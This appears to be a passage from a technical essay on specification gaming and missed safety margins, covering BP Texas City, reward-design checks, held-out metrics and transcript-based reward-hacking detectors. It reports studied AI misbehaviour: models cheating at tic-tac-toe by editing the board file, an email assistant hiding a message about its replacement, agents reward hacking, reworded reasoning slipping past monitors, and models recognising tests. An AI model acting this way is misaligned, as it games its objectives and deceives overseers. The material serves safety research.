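The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 is a well-documented example. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that BP had set targets for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in poor repair.

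BP had relied heavily on the personal injury rate to judge the refinery's safety. Falls, cuts and burns raise this rate, but a faulty level gauge on a tower doesn't affect it until there is an accident. In 2007, an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

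Texas City has most of the four features. Spending less on maintenance and training saved money, the injury rate hid the loss of safety margin, and the disaster happened during a start-up, which is rarer and more dangerous than steady running. Repair is less certain, because although better measures of process safety might have prompted BP to act, the investigators found many other causes, including tired operators and occupied trailers parked too close to the unit. The pressure to cut came from cost targets rather than the injury rate, which failed as a check on them.

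People at the refinery also knew more than its injury rate showed. Consultants had surveyed the workforce months before the explosion and found that many workers feared a fatal accident. The survey didn't prevent the explosion, but it gave managers a chance to act. A learning algorithm trained on costs and injury rates would have had no such warning unless its designers had supplied one.

### What a collection leaves out

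A catalogue can prove that something happens. One true case, such as the fusion experiment, is enough to show that a learned controller can strain a real machine. Multiple cases can also show that a problem isn't confined to one method. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew tall and fell over, which moved them a long way, and reinforcement learning later produced much the same behaviour. In her interview with AI Impacts, Krakovna rated the evidence for specification gaming as strong, partly because of the examples on her list and partly because human systems have the same problem. That rating is reasonable for the claim that specification gaming occurs.

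A collection of cases can't show how often an omission does harm. Suppose that 1,000 research teams each leave something out of an objective, and collectors publish the 26 best stories of the harm that resulted. The collection could look exactly the same whether 30 teams or 900 lost something important.

The three real collections have this problem because of how their stories were gathered. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI "surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. Every objective leaves out many things, usually without surprising anyone. In Tomilin and colleagues' robot benchmark, for example, one humanoid stayed below a ceiling limit that its learning algorithm ignored, and nobody would send that story to a collection.

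Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, but 26 stories chosen because they were surprising can't show how common such behaviour is. Their remark that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes is better evidence, because those developers have also seen reward functions that worked.

Collections can also miss harm. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat a surprise as a nuisance, so they fix the bug, rerun the experiment and never publish what happened. Lost safety margins are even more likely to go unrecorded because the loss is hidden. If no physicist had recognized the problem with the coils, the fusion controller would have been recorded as a success. The shortage of such cases in the collections is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

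Hindsight makes the stories harder to judge. Lehman and colleagues warn that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. A reader who thinks any competent designer would have protected the coils is judging with information the designers didn't have in mind at the time.

Larger collections don't necessarily solve these problems. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, mentions two such collections, TRACE and Terminal Wrench. TRACE contains 517 records of agents at work, sorted into 54 categories of reward hacking, and GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks. Terminal Wrench has 3,632 records of exploits on 331 tasks. Both give researchers plenty of material for testing detectors, but the tasks in Terminal Wrench were chosen because agents can hack them, so it can't show what share of all tasks are hackable.

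To estimate a rate, researchers have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) did this with a game of tic-tac-toe that language models could not win fairly, but they could cheat by editing the file that stored the board. With no extra instructions, none of the three models cheated. When the prompt asked for creativity, DeepSeek's R1 cheated in 81% of games and OpenAI's o3-mini in 80%. A prompt that encouraged bad behaviour led o3-mini to edit the file 75% of the time but o1 only 11%. A collection might accurately record this as one story about an AI that rewrote the board to win, but that would leave out how much the cheating depended on the prompt and the model.

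A rate also needs a baseline. In one test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a language model manages a user's email and receives a message about a possible replacement for itself. The model sometimes hides this message from the user. A single instance doesn't show gaming, because an email assistant might hide any message by mistake or because it looks unimportant. The researchers therefore count it as gaming only if the model hides this message more often than ordinary ones.

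A proper count of omitted quantities would start with objectives chosen before anyone knew the results. Researchers would list what each objective left out, measure those quantities before and after optimization, and report even the ones that didn't change. Pan and colleagues came fairly close with their nine flawed rewards, since they also reported the rewards that did no harm. But they made the rewards flawed on purpose, so their study can't be used to estimate how often an objective written in good faith leaves out something that optimization will use up.

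## Can an omission be found by examining the objective?

Most designers look for mistakes in a reward by training a system on it and watching what the system does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Trial and error catches failures that people can see, such as a boat going round in circles. But a system that is using up a safety margin can appear to perform well, so the designer may see nothing to correct. Several other methods examine the objective before training begins.

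### What trial and error does to a reward

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible free of hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

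A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would have matched the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added something to guide the learning, and 53% submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant set the reward at −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. Most participants chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

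Participants also overfitted their rewards to one algorithm. With one participant's reward, the algorithm DDQN kept the agent free of hunger for an average of 232,055 steps during training, compared with only 107 for A2C. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs, but still large. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test of overfitting, because a much better result under any one of the three was enough to count.

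The study covers only one simple task, but it suggests that a reward tuned by trial and error may stop working when the algorithm changes.

### Starting from what could go wrong

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm they want to prevent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. In a teaching example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a spacecraft's computer turns off its thruster in mid-air because vibration from the landing legs has triggered the touchdown signal.

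The analysis has four steps, which also work for the invented city with two 100 MW power lines:

1. List the losses, such as a blackout, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. One hazard here is a state in which the failure of one line would overload the other.
2. Map who or what controls the system, with which actions and on what information. The city's controller sets the imports and the local plant's output, and it receives readings of demand and line flows.
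3. Identify unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. An action can be missing, badly timed, too large or small, or wrong for the situation. Raising imports above 100 MW is unsafe if the local plant can't respond quickly.
4. Work out why the controller might act that way. In this case each extra megawatt of imports saves $30 an hour, and the objective has no term that would discourage it.

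Analysts then turn the hazards into constraints, such as a limit on imports of what one line could carry alone.

A designer can find gaps in the objective by checking, for each hazard on the list, whether the score worsens as the system approaches it. In the city, the hourly cost keeps falling as imports rise past 100 MW, so the objective omits the safety margin.

STPA is well suited to analyzing safety margins because it defines hazards in terms of worst-case conditions. An analyst has to consider what would happen during a breakdown, even if a spare generator has never been needed.

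*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It lists four losses: injury to people, damage to property, damage to the drone and mission failure. It also identifies three hazards and takes a speed limit from the drone's operating requirements. The table compares these with an invented reward that gives 10 points for a delivery and deducts 10 for a collision and a little for each second of flight.

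| Hazard or requirement | Closest term in the invented reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle | Collision penalty | Passing at 0.01 m costs nothing |
| Failing to reach the destination | Delivery points | None |
| Failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre | Collision penalty | A violent turn costs nothing unless the drone crashes |
| Flying faster than 15 m/s | Time penalty | Flying too fast raises the score |

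The battery doesn't appear in any of the three hazards. Analysts who ask why the drone might fail to reach its destination could well think of a flat battery, but STPA can't guarantee that they will, because it only gives them an orderly way to use what they know about the system. STPA also doesn't determine how much weight a missing term should have.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their version gives no formal guarantees. Its later steps also need a trained agent, because analysts can't read the unsafe actions directly from a neural network.

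Researchers have recently begun applying STPA to advanced AI as well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a hazard could arise even if every AI in a larger system operates exactly as trained. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify hazards in language models' use of software tools, then enforcing limits on where information can flow. These papers mainly demonstrate how to apply the method, so they provide little evidence of how often it would catch a missing reward term.

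### Eight checks on a reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for reward functions and tried them on 19 published papers about self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. Failing any of the first four checks in the table indicates a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Result |
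|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of measuring results? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it set a sensible limit on risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can a system learn a loophole? | No obviously catastrophic cases |
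| Is anything missing? | No count given |
| Does it count anything twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper fully describe the task and reward? | Only 1 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but most of the rewards scored the crash higher.

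The check on risk finds the point at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a crash costs 10 and staying parked earns 0. If the chance of a crash on each trip is r, driving earns an average of

(1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r.

This is positive if r is less than 1/11, so driving scores higher than staying parked even if almost one trip in 11 ends in a crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 105 km. The penalty for a crash would have to be about 10,000 to make the break-even rate one crash every 100,000 km.

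A car trained on this reward would not necessarily crash so often, because each crash scores 11 points less than a completed trip. It would take safety measures that gain more points by preventing crashes than they lose in other ways. But suppose that driving more slowly would prevent one crash in 250 trips and that a time penalty would take 0.05 points off each slower trip. Preventing the crashes would add only 11/250, or 0.044 points a trip, so driving faster would score higher.

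Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would score better by driving than by staying parked if it crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. That crash-rate estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A designer might object that a heavy crash penalty could teach a car never to move, much as a heavy torque penalty makes standing still the best choice for a robot. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car learns to drive.

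Comparing outcomes can also reveal a missing quantity. If two trips are identical except that the car passes a cyclist with 5 centimetres to spare on one and 1.5 metres on the other, and both get the same score, the reward ignores clearance. But someone has to think of clearance to choose that pair. Knox and colleagues' list of things that matter in driving, such as fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the law and passenger comfort, can prompt a designer to think of more comparisons.

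Software can produce such pairs in large numbers. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for AI agents that search a collection of documents and cite what they find. In records of agents' answers, they replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. In 6.7% of cases, at least one such edit scored as well as the original or better. The reward already penalized these citations, but only by about 0.08 points. When the researchers added a penalty of 1.2 points, no edit matched or beat the original's score on any of the 593 questions.

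Adding more penalties made the reward worse again, and edits succeeded in 3.4% of cases. In one example, the new citation lowered the answer's score by 0.39 points but also removed a separate 0.8-point penalty from the original answer, so the dishonest version scored 0.41 points higher.

Fixing the reward also didn't make trained agents cite unretrieved passages less often. This may be because they rarely cited such passages during training, so the penalty applied in only 18 of 58,368 attempts.

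### Looking for revealing situations

A reward can work well in every situation its designer tried but fail in another. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes new situations to try. The program builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a method that treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete definition.

In one set of experiments, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other vehicles, and the designer chose the weights. If every test scene has wide gaps between cars, the car may drive the same way whether the weight on closeness is small or large, so the designer can't tell which is right. In a scene with a narrow gap, the two weights would lead to different driving.

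The program keeps a sample of the weights that the designer might really want, given the choices so far. For each possible new scene, it estimates how much the designer's response would narrow down this sample. It then shows the designer the most informative scene. The designer revises the weights, and the process repeats.

He and Dragan tested the program with 14 robotics experts from their institution. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and driving off the track, than rewards designed with random scenes or the most crowded ones. The experts also identified problems that the rules missed. In three of the scenes they rated as the clearest failures, the car broke no rule but nearly crashed.

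The program chooses scenes by varying the weights on features the designer has already listed. If none of these features depends on clearance, no choice of weights can represent a preference about it, so the program cannot look for scenes that would test it. The designer might still notice a near miss and add a feature, which the program can then use.

Besides the written reward, this method needs a realistic collection of situations and a way to calculate the best behaviour for many weights. The calculations may be too slow if each one requires training a system.

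### Measuring the distance between rewards

Another approach is to compare a reward with one the designer trusts. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do this, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers a lot without changing which policy is best, and two rewards that are both close to zero can favour opposite policies.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a measure that compares reward functions without training a policy and ignores differences, such as scale, that don't affect behaviour. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed a family of measures that also account for how the environment responds to actions.

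If a robot's only decision is a repeated choice between three routes past a shelf of wine glasses, a STARC distance between two rewards is easy to calculate. We subtract the average from each reward's three values, divide the differences by the square root of the sum of their squares, and measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

| Reward | Fast, narrow route | Middle route | Slow, wide route | Standardized values |
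|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 |
| Speed only, times ten | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 |
| Speed and clearance | 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.41, 0.82, −0.41 |

The distance is zero between the first two rewards and 1.41 between the first and third, on a scale where 2 means exact opposites. A robot trained on speed alone would take the fast route, which is worth 1 under the fuller reward, although another route is worth 4.

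Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss that can result from optimizing one reward in place of the other. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large one means a serious loss is possible. They also prove that EPIC provides neither limit under their definition of loss, although it limits the loss for optimal policies.

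These measures can't help a designer who has no reference reward. They can reveal that clearance is missing only if the reference includes it, and a designer who knew to include it there would probably not have left it out of the original. The measures are more useful when a good reward exists but is impractical to use in training. Two teams could also write rewards independently and compare them. A large distance would give them a reason to look for the source of the disagreement, but both teams could have forgotten the same thing even if the distance is small.

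*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward's ranking of example behaviours matches a person's, without needing a reference reward. Four trips can be paired in six ways. If the two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, with no ties, the match is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two trips tie under the reward but the person strongly prefers one, this suggests that the reward omits whatever makes them different. The comparison can reveal an omitted safety margin only if the examples differ in that margin and the person can see the difference.

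### Language models as reviewers

A language model can draw on a great deal of information about how machines fail and what people care about, so a designer could ask one what a reward leaves out. There is little direct evidence of how many omissions this would find, but studies of software give some idea.

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a language model had to extract every requirement from informal written descriptions. It missed 28 of 71 requirements and added plausible ones that the text didn't contain, such as keeping a safe following distance. Those additions were mistakes in this task, but they could help a designer who is looking for omissions.

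*TestJack* (2026) notes that people who write coding tasks routinely leave out requirements that they expect any reader to infer. It uses a range of models to judge which unstated requirements are obvious. If most of the models meet a requirement that the task doesn't state, a reader can probably infer it. Designers could test rewards in a similar way by asking several models what is missing and starting with the most common answers. Agreement between models is not conclusive, though, because they can all misread a task in the same way.

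*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to look for gaps in the tests that serve as rewards for coding agents. A model tried to write code that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5 found problems in 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but in 35 different tasks across all three. A reviewer that finds nothing may therefore have missed a gap that a stronger model or a second attempt would find.

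The models were less reliable at making repairs. Of the new tests they wrote to close the gaps, 61.9% rejected the correct solution. A model also judged whether new tests blocked the faulty code they were meant to catch. Rajan ran the tests to check 61 of its positive verdicts, and 30 were wrong. This check was possible because each task came with a correct solution, which the designer of a new reward usually doesn't have.

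Even an accurate list of gaps doesn't show which ones a system will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied a language model that graded another model's answers during training. Before training, the researchers measured how often the grader accepted each kind of bad answer and how often the other model produced it. Predictions based on both measurements identified the exploited flaw in three of four runs. The grader's error rate alone didn't identify it in any run, because training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model being graded sometimes gives it.

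## Can an omission be found by testing the trained system?

A review of the objective finds only the gaps that someone, or some program, thinks to look for. Training the system provides further evidence, because engineers can then measure what it gives up as its score improves. A test for an omitted safety margin has four steps:

1. Choose quantities that the objective leaves out, such as a drone's remaining charge at landing, and record them in every test. They are held-out metrics as long as nobody optimizes the system for them.
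2. Train several versions of the system under different amounts of optimization pressure, for example with longer training or larger networks.
3. Look for metrics that get worse as the score rises.
4. Force the rare events that the margins exist for, such as the failure of a power line.

### A score that the agent never sees

The environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* have a hidden performance function, a held-out metric that scores the agent on what the designers really want. The paper calls a task a specification problem if this function differs from the visible reward, and a robustness problem if the two are the same.

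In one specification problem, an agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point for every step. Half the time, a tile on the way stops the agent and holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button disables this interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 15. The direct route then earns 40 points half the time and −100 otherwise, an average of −30, while the detour always earns 35. An agent that maximizes the visible reward will therefore press the button. The performance function counts only episodes without an interruption, so it scores the direct route at 40 and the detour at 35.

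Two standard learning algorithms scored quite well on the visible reward in these tasks but poorly on the hidden function. The paper describes this as unsurprising, since the algorithms had no way to handle a difference between the two.

Engineers can't copy this arrangement exactly, because nobody can write down the complete performance function outside a toy world. But they can record some of the quantities it would include, such as a drone's remaining charge or a power line's spare capacity.

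### Raising the optimization pressure

Suppose that engineers train a drone for coverage and save the policy at four points. They fly each version 100 times in simulation, with these invented results:

| Training steps | Coverage score | Average charge at landing | Lowest charge at landing | Average clearance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 61 | 38% | 30% | 2.1 m |
| 3 million | 74 | 31% | 21% | 2.2 m |
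| 10 million | 82 | 24% | 11% | 2.0 m |
| 30 million | 86 | 19% | 3% | 2.1 m |

All 400 flights land safely, so counting crashes would not distinguish the four versions. But the charge left at landing falls steadily as the score rises, which suggests that the drone is using its reserve to increase coverage. The lowest charge is more informative than the average, because a drone that usually lands with 19% can still have so little left on its worst flight that a gust of wind could make it crash.

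The clearance hardly changes, so the drone doesn't seem to be trading it away at these levels of training. That could change suddenly with more training, as behaviour did with larger networks in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues. The sweep should therefore go beyond the strength engineers plan to deploy, with several training runs at each level to separate a trend from chance.

Testing a single policy can miss an omission. Pan and colleagues also ran individual policies 30 times each and found that the proxy and the true reward were usually positively and fairly strongly correlated across runs, even in tasks where further optimization lowered the true reward. A drone, for example, covers more ground on a calm day and also lands with more charge, so the two can be correlated across flights even if training increases the ground covered and reduces the remaining charge.

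### Waiting for a failure

The most obvious test is to run the system and see whether it fails. This takes a very long time if failures are rare.

Suppose that a system has a chance p of failing in any given hour, and that the hours are independent. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a system with a rate of p would get through it only 5% of the time. This happens when pn is about 3, so

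n ≈ 3/p.

By the rule of three, showing that failures occur less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days of continuous running. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. Showing that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 34 years without a failure, and engineers who retrain the system during that time have to start the test again.

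If a system runs for 200 hours without a failure, testers can conclude only that it fails, on average, less than once in about 67 hours.

Suppose that one of the invented city's two 100 MW lines fails every 5,000 hours on average. A controller that imports all 150 MW has no margin for losing a line, but it would still have a 55% chance of completing a 3,000-hour test without a blackout.

### Forcing the event

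Testers can find the missing margin on the first attempt by disconnecting one of the city's lines in a simulation, because all 150 MW then shifts to a line that can carry only 100 MW.

Forcing outages also makes it much easier to estimate a low failure rate. The rate of blackouts caused by line failures is the rate of line failures multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to a blackout. Engineers can often take the rate of line failures from the records of many similar lines, which leaves only the controller's response to test. If 300 forced outages cause no blackout, the rule of three puts the chance of a blackout after a line failure below 1%. With a line failure every 5,000 hours, blackouts would then occur less than once in 500,000 hours. Showing the same thing through ordinary running would take about 170 years.

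This calculation assumes that the forced outages resemble real ones. Lines may fail more often in storms and heat waves, when demand can also be high. If testers force outages only on mild days, the controller will look safer than it is.

Testers can also measure how much margin is left by making the event gradually worse. After disconnecting one line, they could lower the limit of the other until that line overloads. A controller that imports 100 MW would fail as soon as they lowered the limit, while one that imports 80 MW would fail only when the limit fell below 80 MW.

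*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a small test of this kind. An agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge that never moves during training, and the test then shifts the bridge by one cell. The paper suggests that one policy that might cope is to stay as far from the lava as possible, although an agent seeking the shortest route has no reason to do so during training.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

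Engineers may be unable to measure a quantity they care about, so Pan and colleagues set a task for detectors that have no access to the true reward. Each detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic.

Their own detectors run the new policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action. They summarize the differences over the whole run by their average or range. The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50%. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard ways to measure the difference between sets of probabilities.

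| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average, Jensen-Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, too narrow a scope | 9 of 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
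| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the range worked well and the averages didn't, but on the bottleneck task the averages did better, so someone with a new problem wouldn't know which to use. The samples are also very small. The first task has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so the gap between 81% and 76% is a single pair.

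These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not how harmful it is. A policy that has found a real efficiency will also differ. An alarm is therefore mainly a reason to look more closely. The absence of an alarm is weak reassurance about a safety margin, since the trusted policy may already lack it.

### Detectors that read transcripts

Language-model agents leave a transcript of their commands, and often of their reasoning, which other programs can search for signs of gaming. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network to do this, using transcripts from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), the collection of exploits on hackable tasks. On tasks outside its training data, the network caught 83% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs.

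Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the small network costs about a millionth of a dollar per transcript, compared with about a cent for having GPT-5.4 read it. They say the true ratio between the two costs could be anywhere from a thousand to a hundred thousand. On 442 transcripts that both detectors judged, the small network caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%, each with 5% false alarms.

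The comparison may overstate the small network's performance. Researchers had told the agents to hack, and a language model had then rewritten the hackers' messages to remove references to hacking. The language model did not rewrite the honest transcripts, so the network may have learned partly to recognize the rewriter's style.

Both detectors also depend on the agent's written reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.4's detection rate in the original Terminal Wrench experiments fell from 82% to 44%, and the small network's fell from 83% to 9%. A new network trained only on commands and their results detected 23%. When Belenky and colleagues had a language model reword the reasoning in 30 detected hacks, seven went undetected.

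When hacks are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate makes most alarms false. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 runs contain a hack. A detector with the small network's error rates would catch 83 of the hacks and flag about 5,000 runs without one, so only one alarm in 61 would be real.

Results vary widely between detectors and kinds of transcript:

- Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six general-purpose language models on examples from public collections. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Four of the stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long transcripts with tool use than on the other examples.
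- The benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows how little there may be to find. Its transcripts come from agents doing machine-learning research and have a median length of over a million characters. The median number of hacking commands in each is one.
- In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 transcripts without seeing the grader's code or the system's internal records. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than tossing a coin.

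A lost safety margin may be harder to find than any of these hacks. An agent that reads an answer key or overwrites a test does something an honest agent has no reason to do. But when an agent switches off spare generators to save money, its transcript looks like ordinary work, and a reader would notice the problem only if they knew what the generators were for.

### A loop of search, inspection and repair

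When a test does expose an exploit, engineers can repair the objective and optimize again. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used this process to design solar collectors in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. Flat panels catch little light when the sun is low, so the researchers looked for three-dimensional structures that would collect more. A language model wrote and revised programs that generated shapes, and a simulator scored each shape by the energy it would collect in Boston on 21 June 2011.

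The search soon found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but their panels floated in mid-air. Light could pass under the floating panels and reach others below. The researchers' coding agent detected this and proposed a new check. A program starts from the panels that touch the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. The design gets a heavy penalty if the program cannot reach every panel this way.

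The next winners contained overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator tested for shadows by tracing rays of light with limited numerical precision, and it missed panels that were extremely close together. Light passed through solid material, so several panels could collect the same light.

In each round of the loop, the search generated designs, the simulator scored them, and the coding agent and a human expert inspected the results for violations of physics. The coding agent then patched the simulator or the score, and the search began again.

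After these repairs, the search produced designs that the researchers accepted as valid. The best one collected 2.9% more energy than an open cube with the same panel area, which human designers had proposed in 2012. Another used 40% less material than the cube and collected 89% as much energy. The best valid design collected about 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, a real improvement but much smaller than the one the floating panels had appeared to give.

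The loop worked well against broken physics, partly because floating panels look obviously wrong. It offers less protection against a missing margin. The support check requires only that panels share corners, so a panel attached at a single point would pass, and the score has no term for wind or snow. The score also covers just one day, and one of the final designs has panels tilted at 19° to match the height of the midday sun on that date. Brenner and colleagues chose a single day as an illustration, but a builder who relied on the score alone could end up with a structure that works poorly in December and breaks in a gale.

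An inspector who looks only for violations of physics would find neither problem. A held-out metric for wind load would reveal one of them, but only if someone had thought to test for wind.

### Metrics that stop being held out

Once engineers add a metric to the score, the system optimizes for it, so the metric is no longer an independent check. A solar design that passes the support check after the repair may be well supported, or the search may have found a way to pass without much support. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the policy would then be optimizing against the detector.

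The same thing happens, more slowly, if engineers leave the score alone and use the metric to choose between versions. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe policies. If a team trains 20 unsafe policies and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

(This assumes that the errors are independent.) The team then deploys the policy that passed, although the test's error rate is still only 5%.

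A partial solution is for engineers to divide the metrics and forced events into two groups, using one freely during development and saving the other for the final version. If that version fails and they retrain it, they need a new final test. This can become expensive, and a system has a limited number of margins to measure. New conditions are easier to find than new metrics. For example, a team that has already tested the loss of each line on a summer afternoon could save the same losses on a winter evening for the final test.

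### Systems that recognize a test

A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently during it. The supervision task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a simple version of this problem. The agent can tell whether a supervisor is present, and the visible reward includes a penalty for taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is there. The hidden performance function always includes the penalty. The paper compares this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

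Language models can often infer that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic looked for such an effect in audits of its own model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look safer than it is.

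A grid controller can have a similar problem without reasoning about tests. If every outage in training comes at the start of an episode, the controller may learn to keep a reserve for the first hour and then use it up. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections to give an agent a constant incentive to behave well. Engineers could similarly force outages at random times, as the opponent in the 2020 grid competition did.

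## What protects quantities that nobody thought to name?

When a review or test finds an omission, the usual fix is to add a penalty or constraint. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried this on a simulated robot that cleans a small grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts the cells where a cheap sensor detects no dirt, while the true reward counts the loads that reach the bin. The robot can therefore raise the proxy without raising the true reward by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

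A robot trained on the proxy alone scored 23 out of 24 while covering two cells and delivering nothing. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 points for each covered cell and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. This robot also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads.

The penalty did not quite remove both tricks. Each load that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or abandoned, so

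gain in proxy = deliveries + covered cells + abandoned loads.

For the second robot, Osei reports a gain of 3 and two deliveries. The robot covered nothing, so it must have been holding the third load when time ran out, although Osei writes that abandonment had disappeared. Along with the penalty, demonstrations of honest cleaning also contributed to the robot's performance. They made up half of each training batch, and in an earlier version that lost them, the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot.

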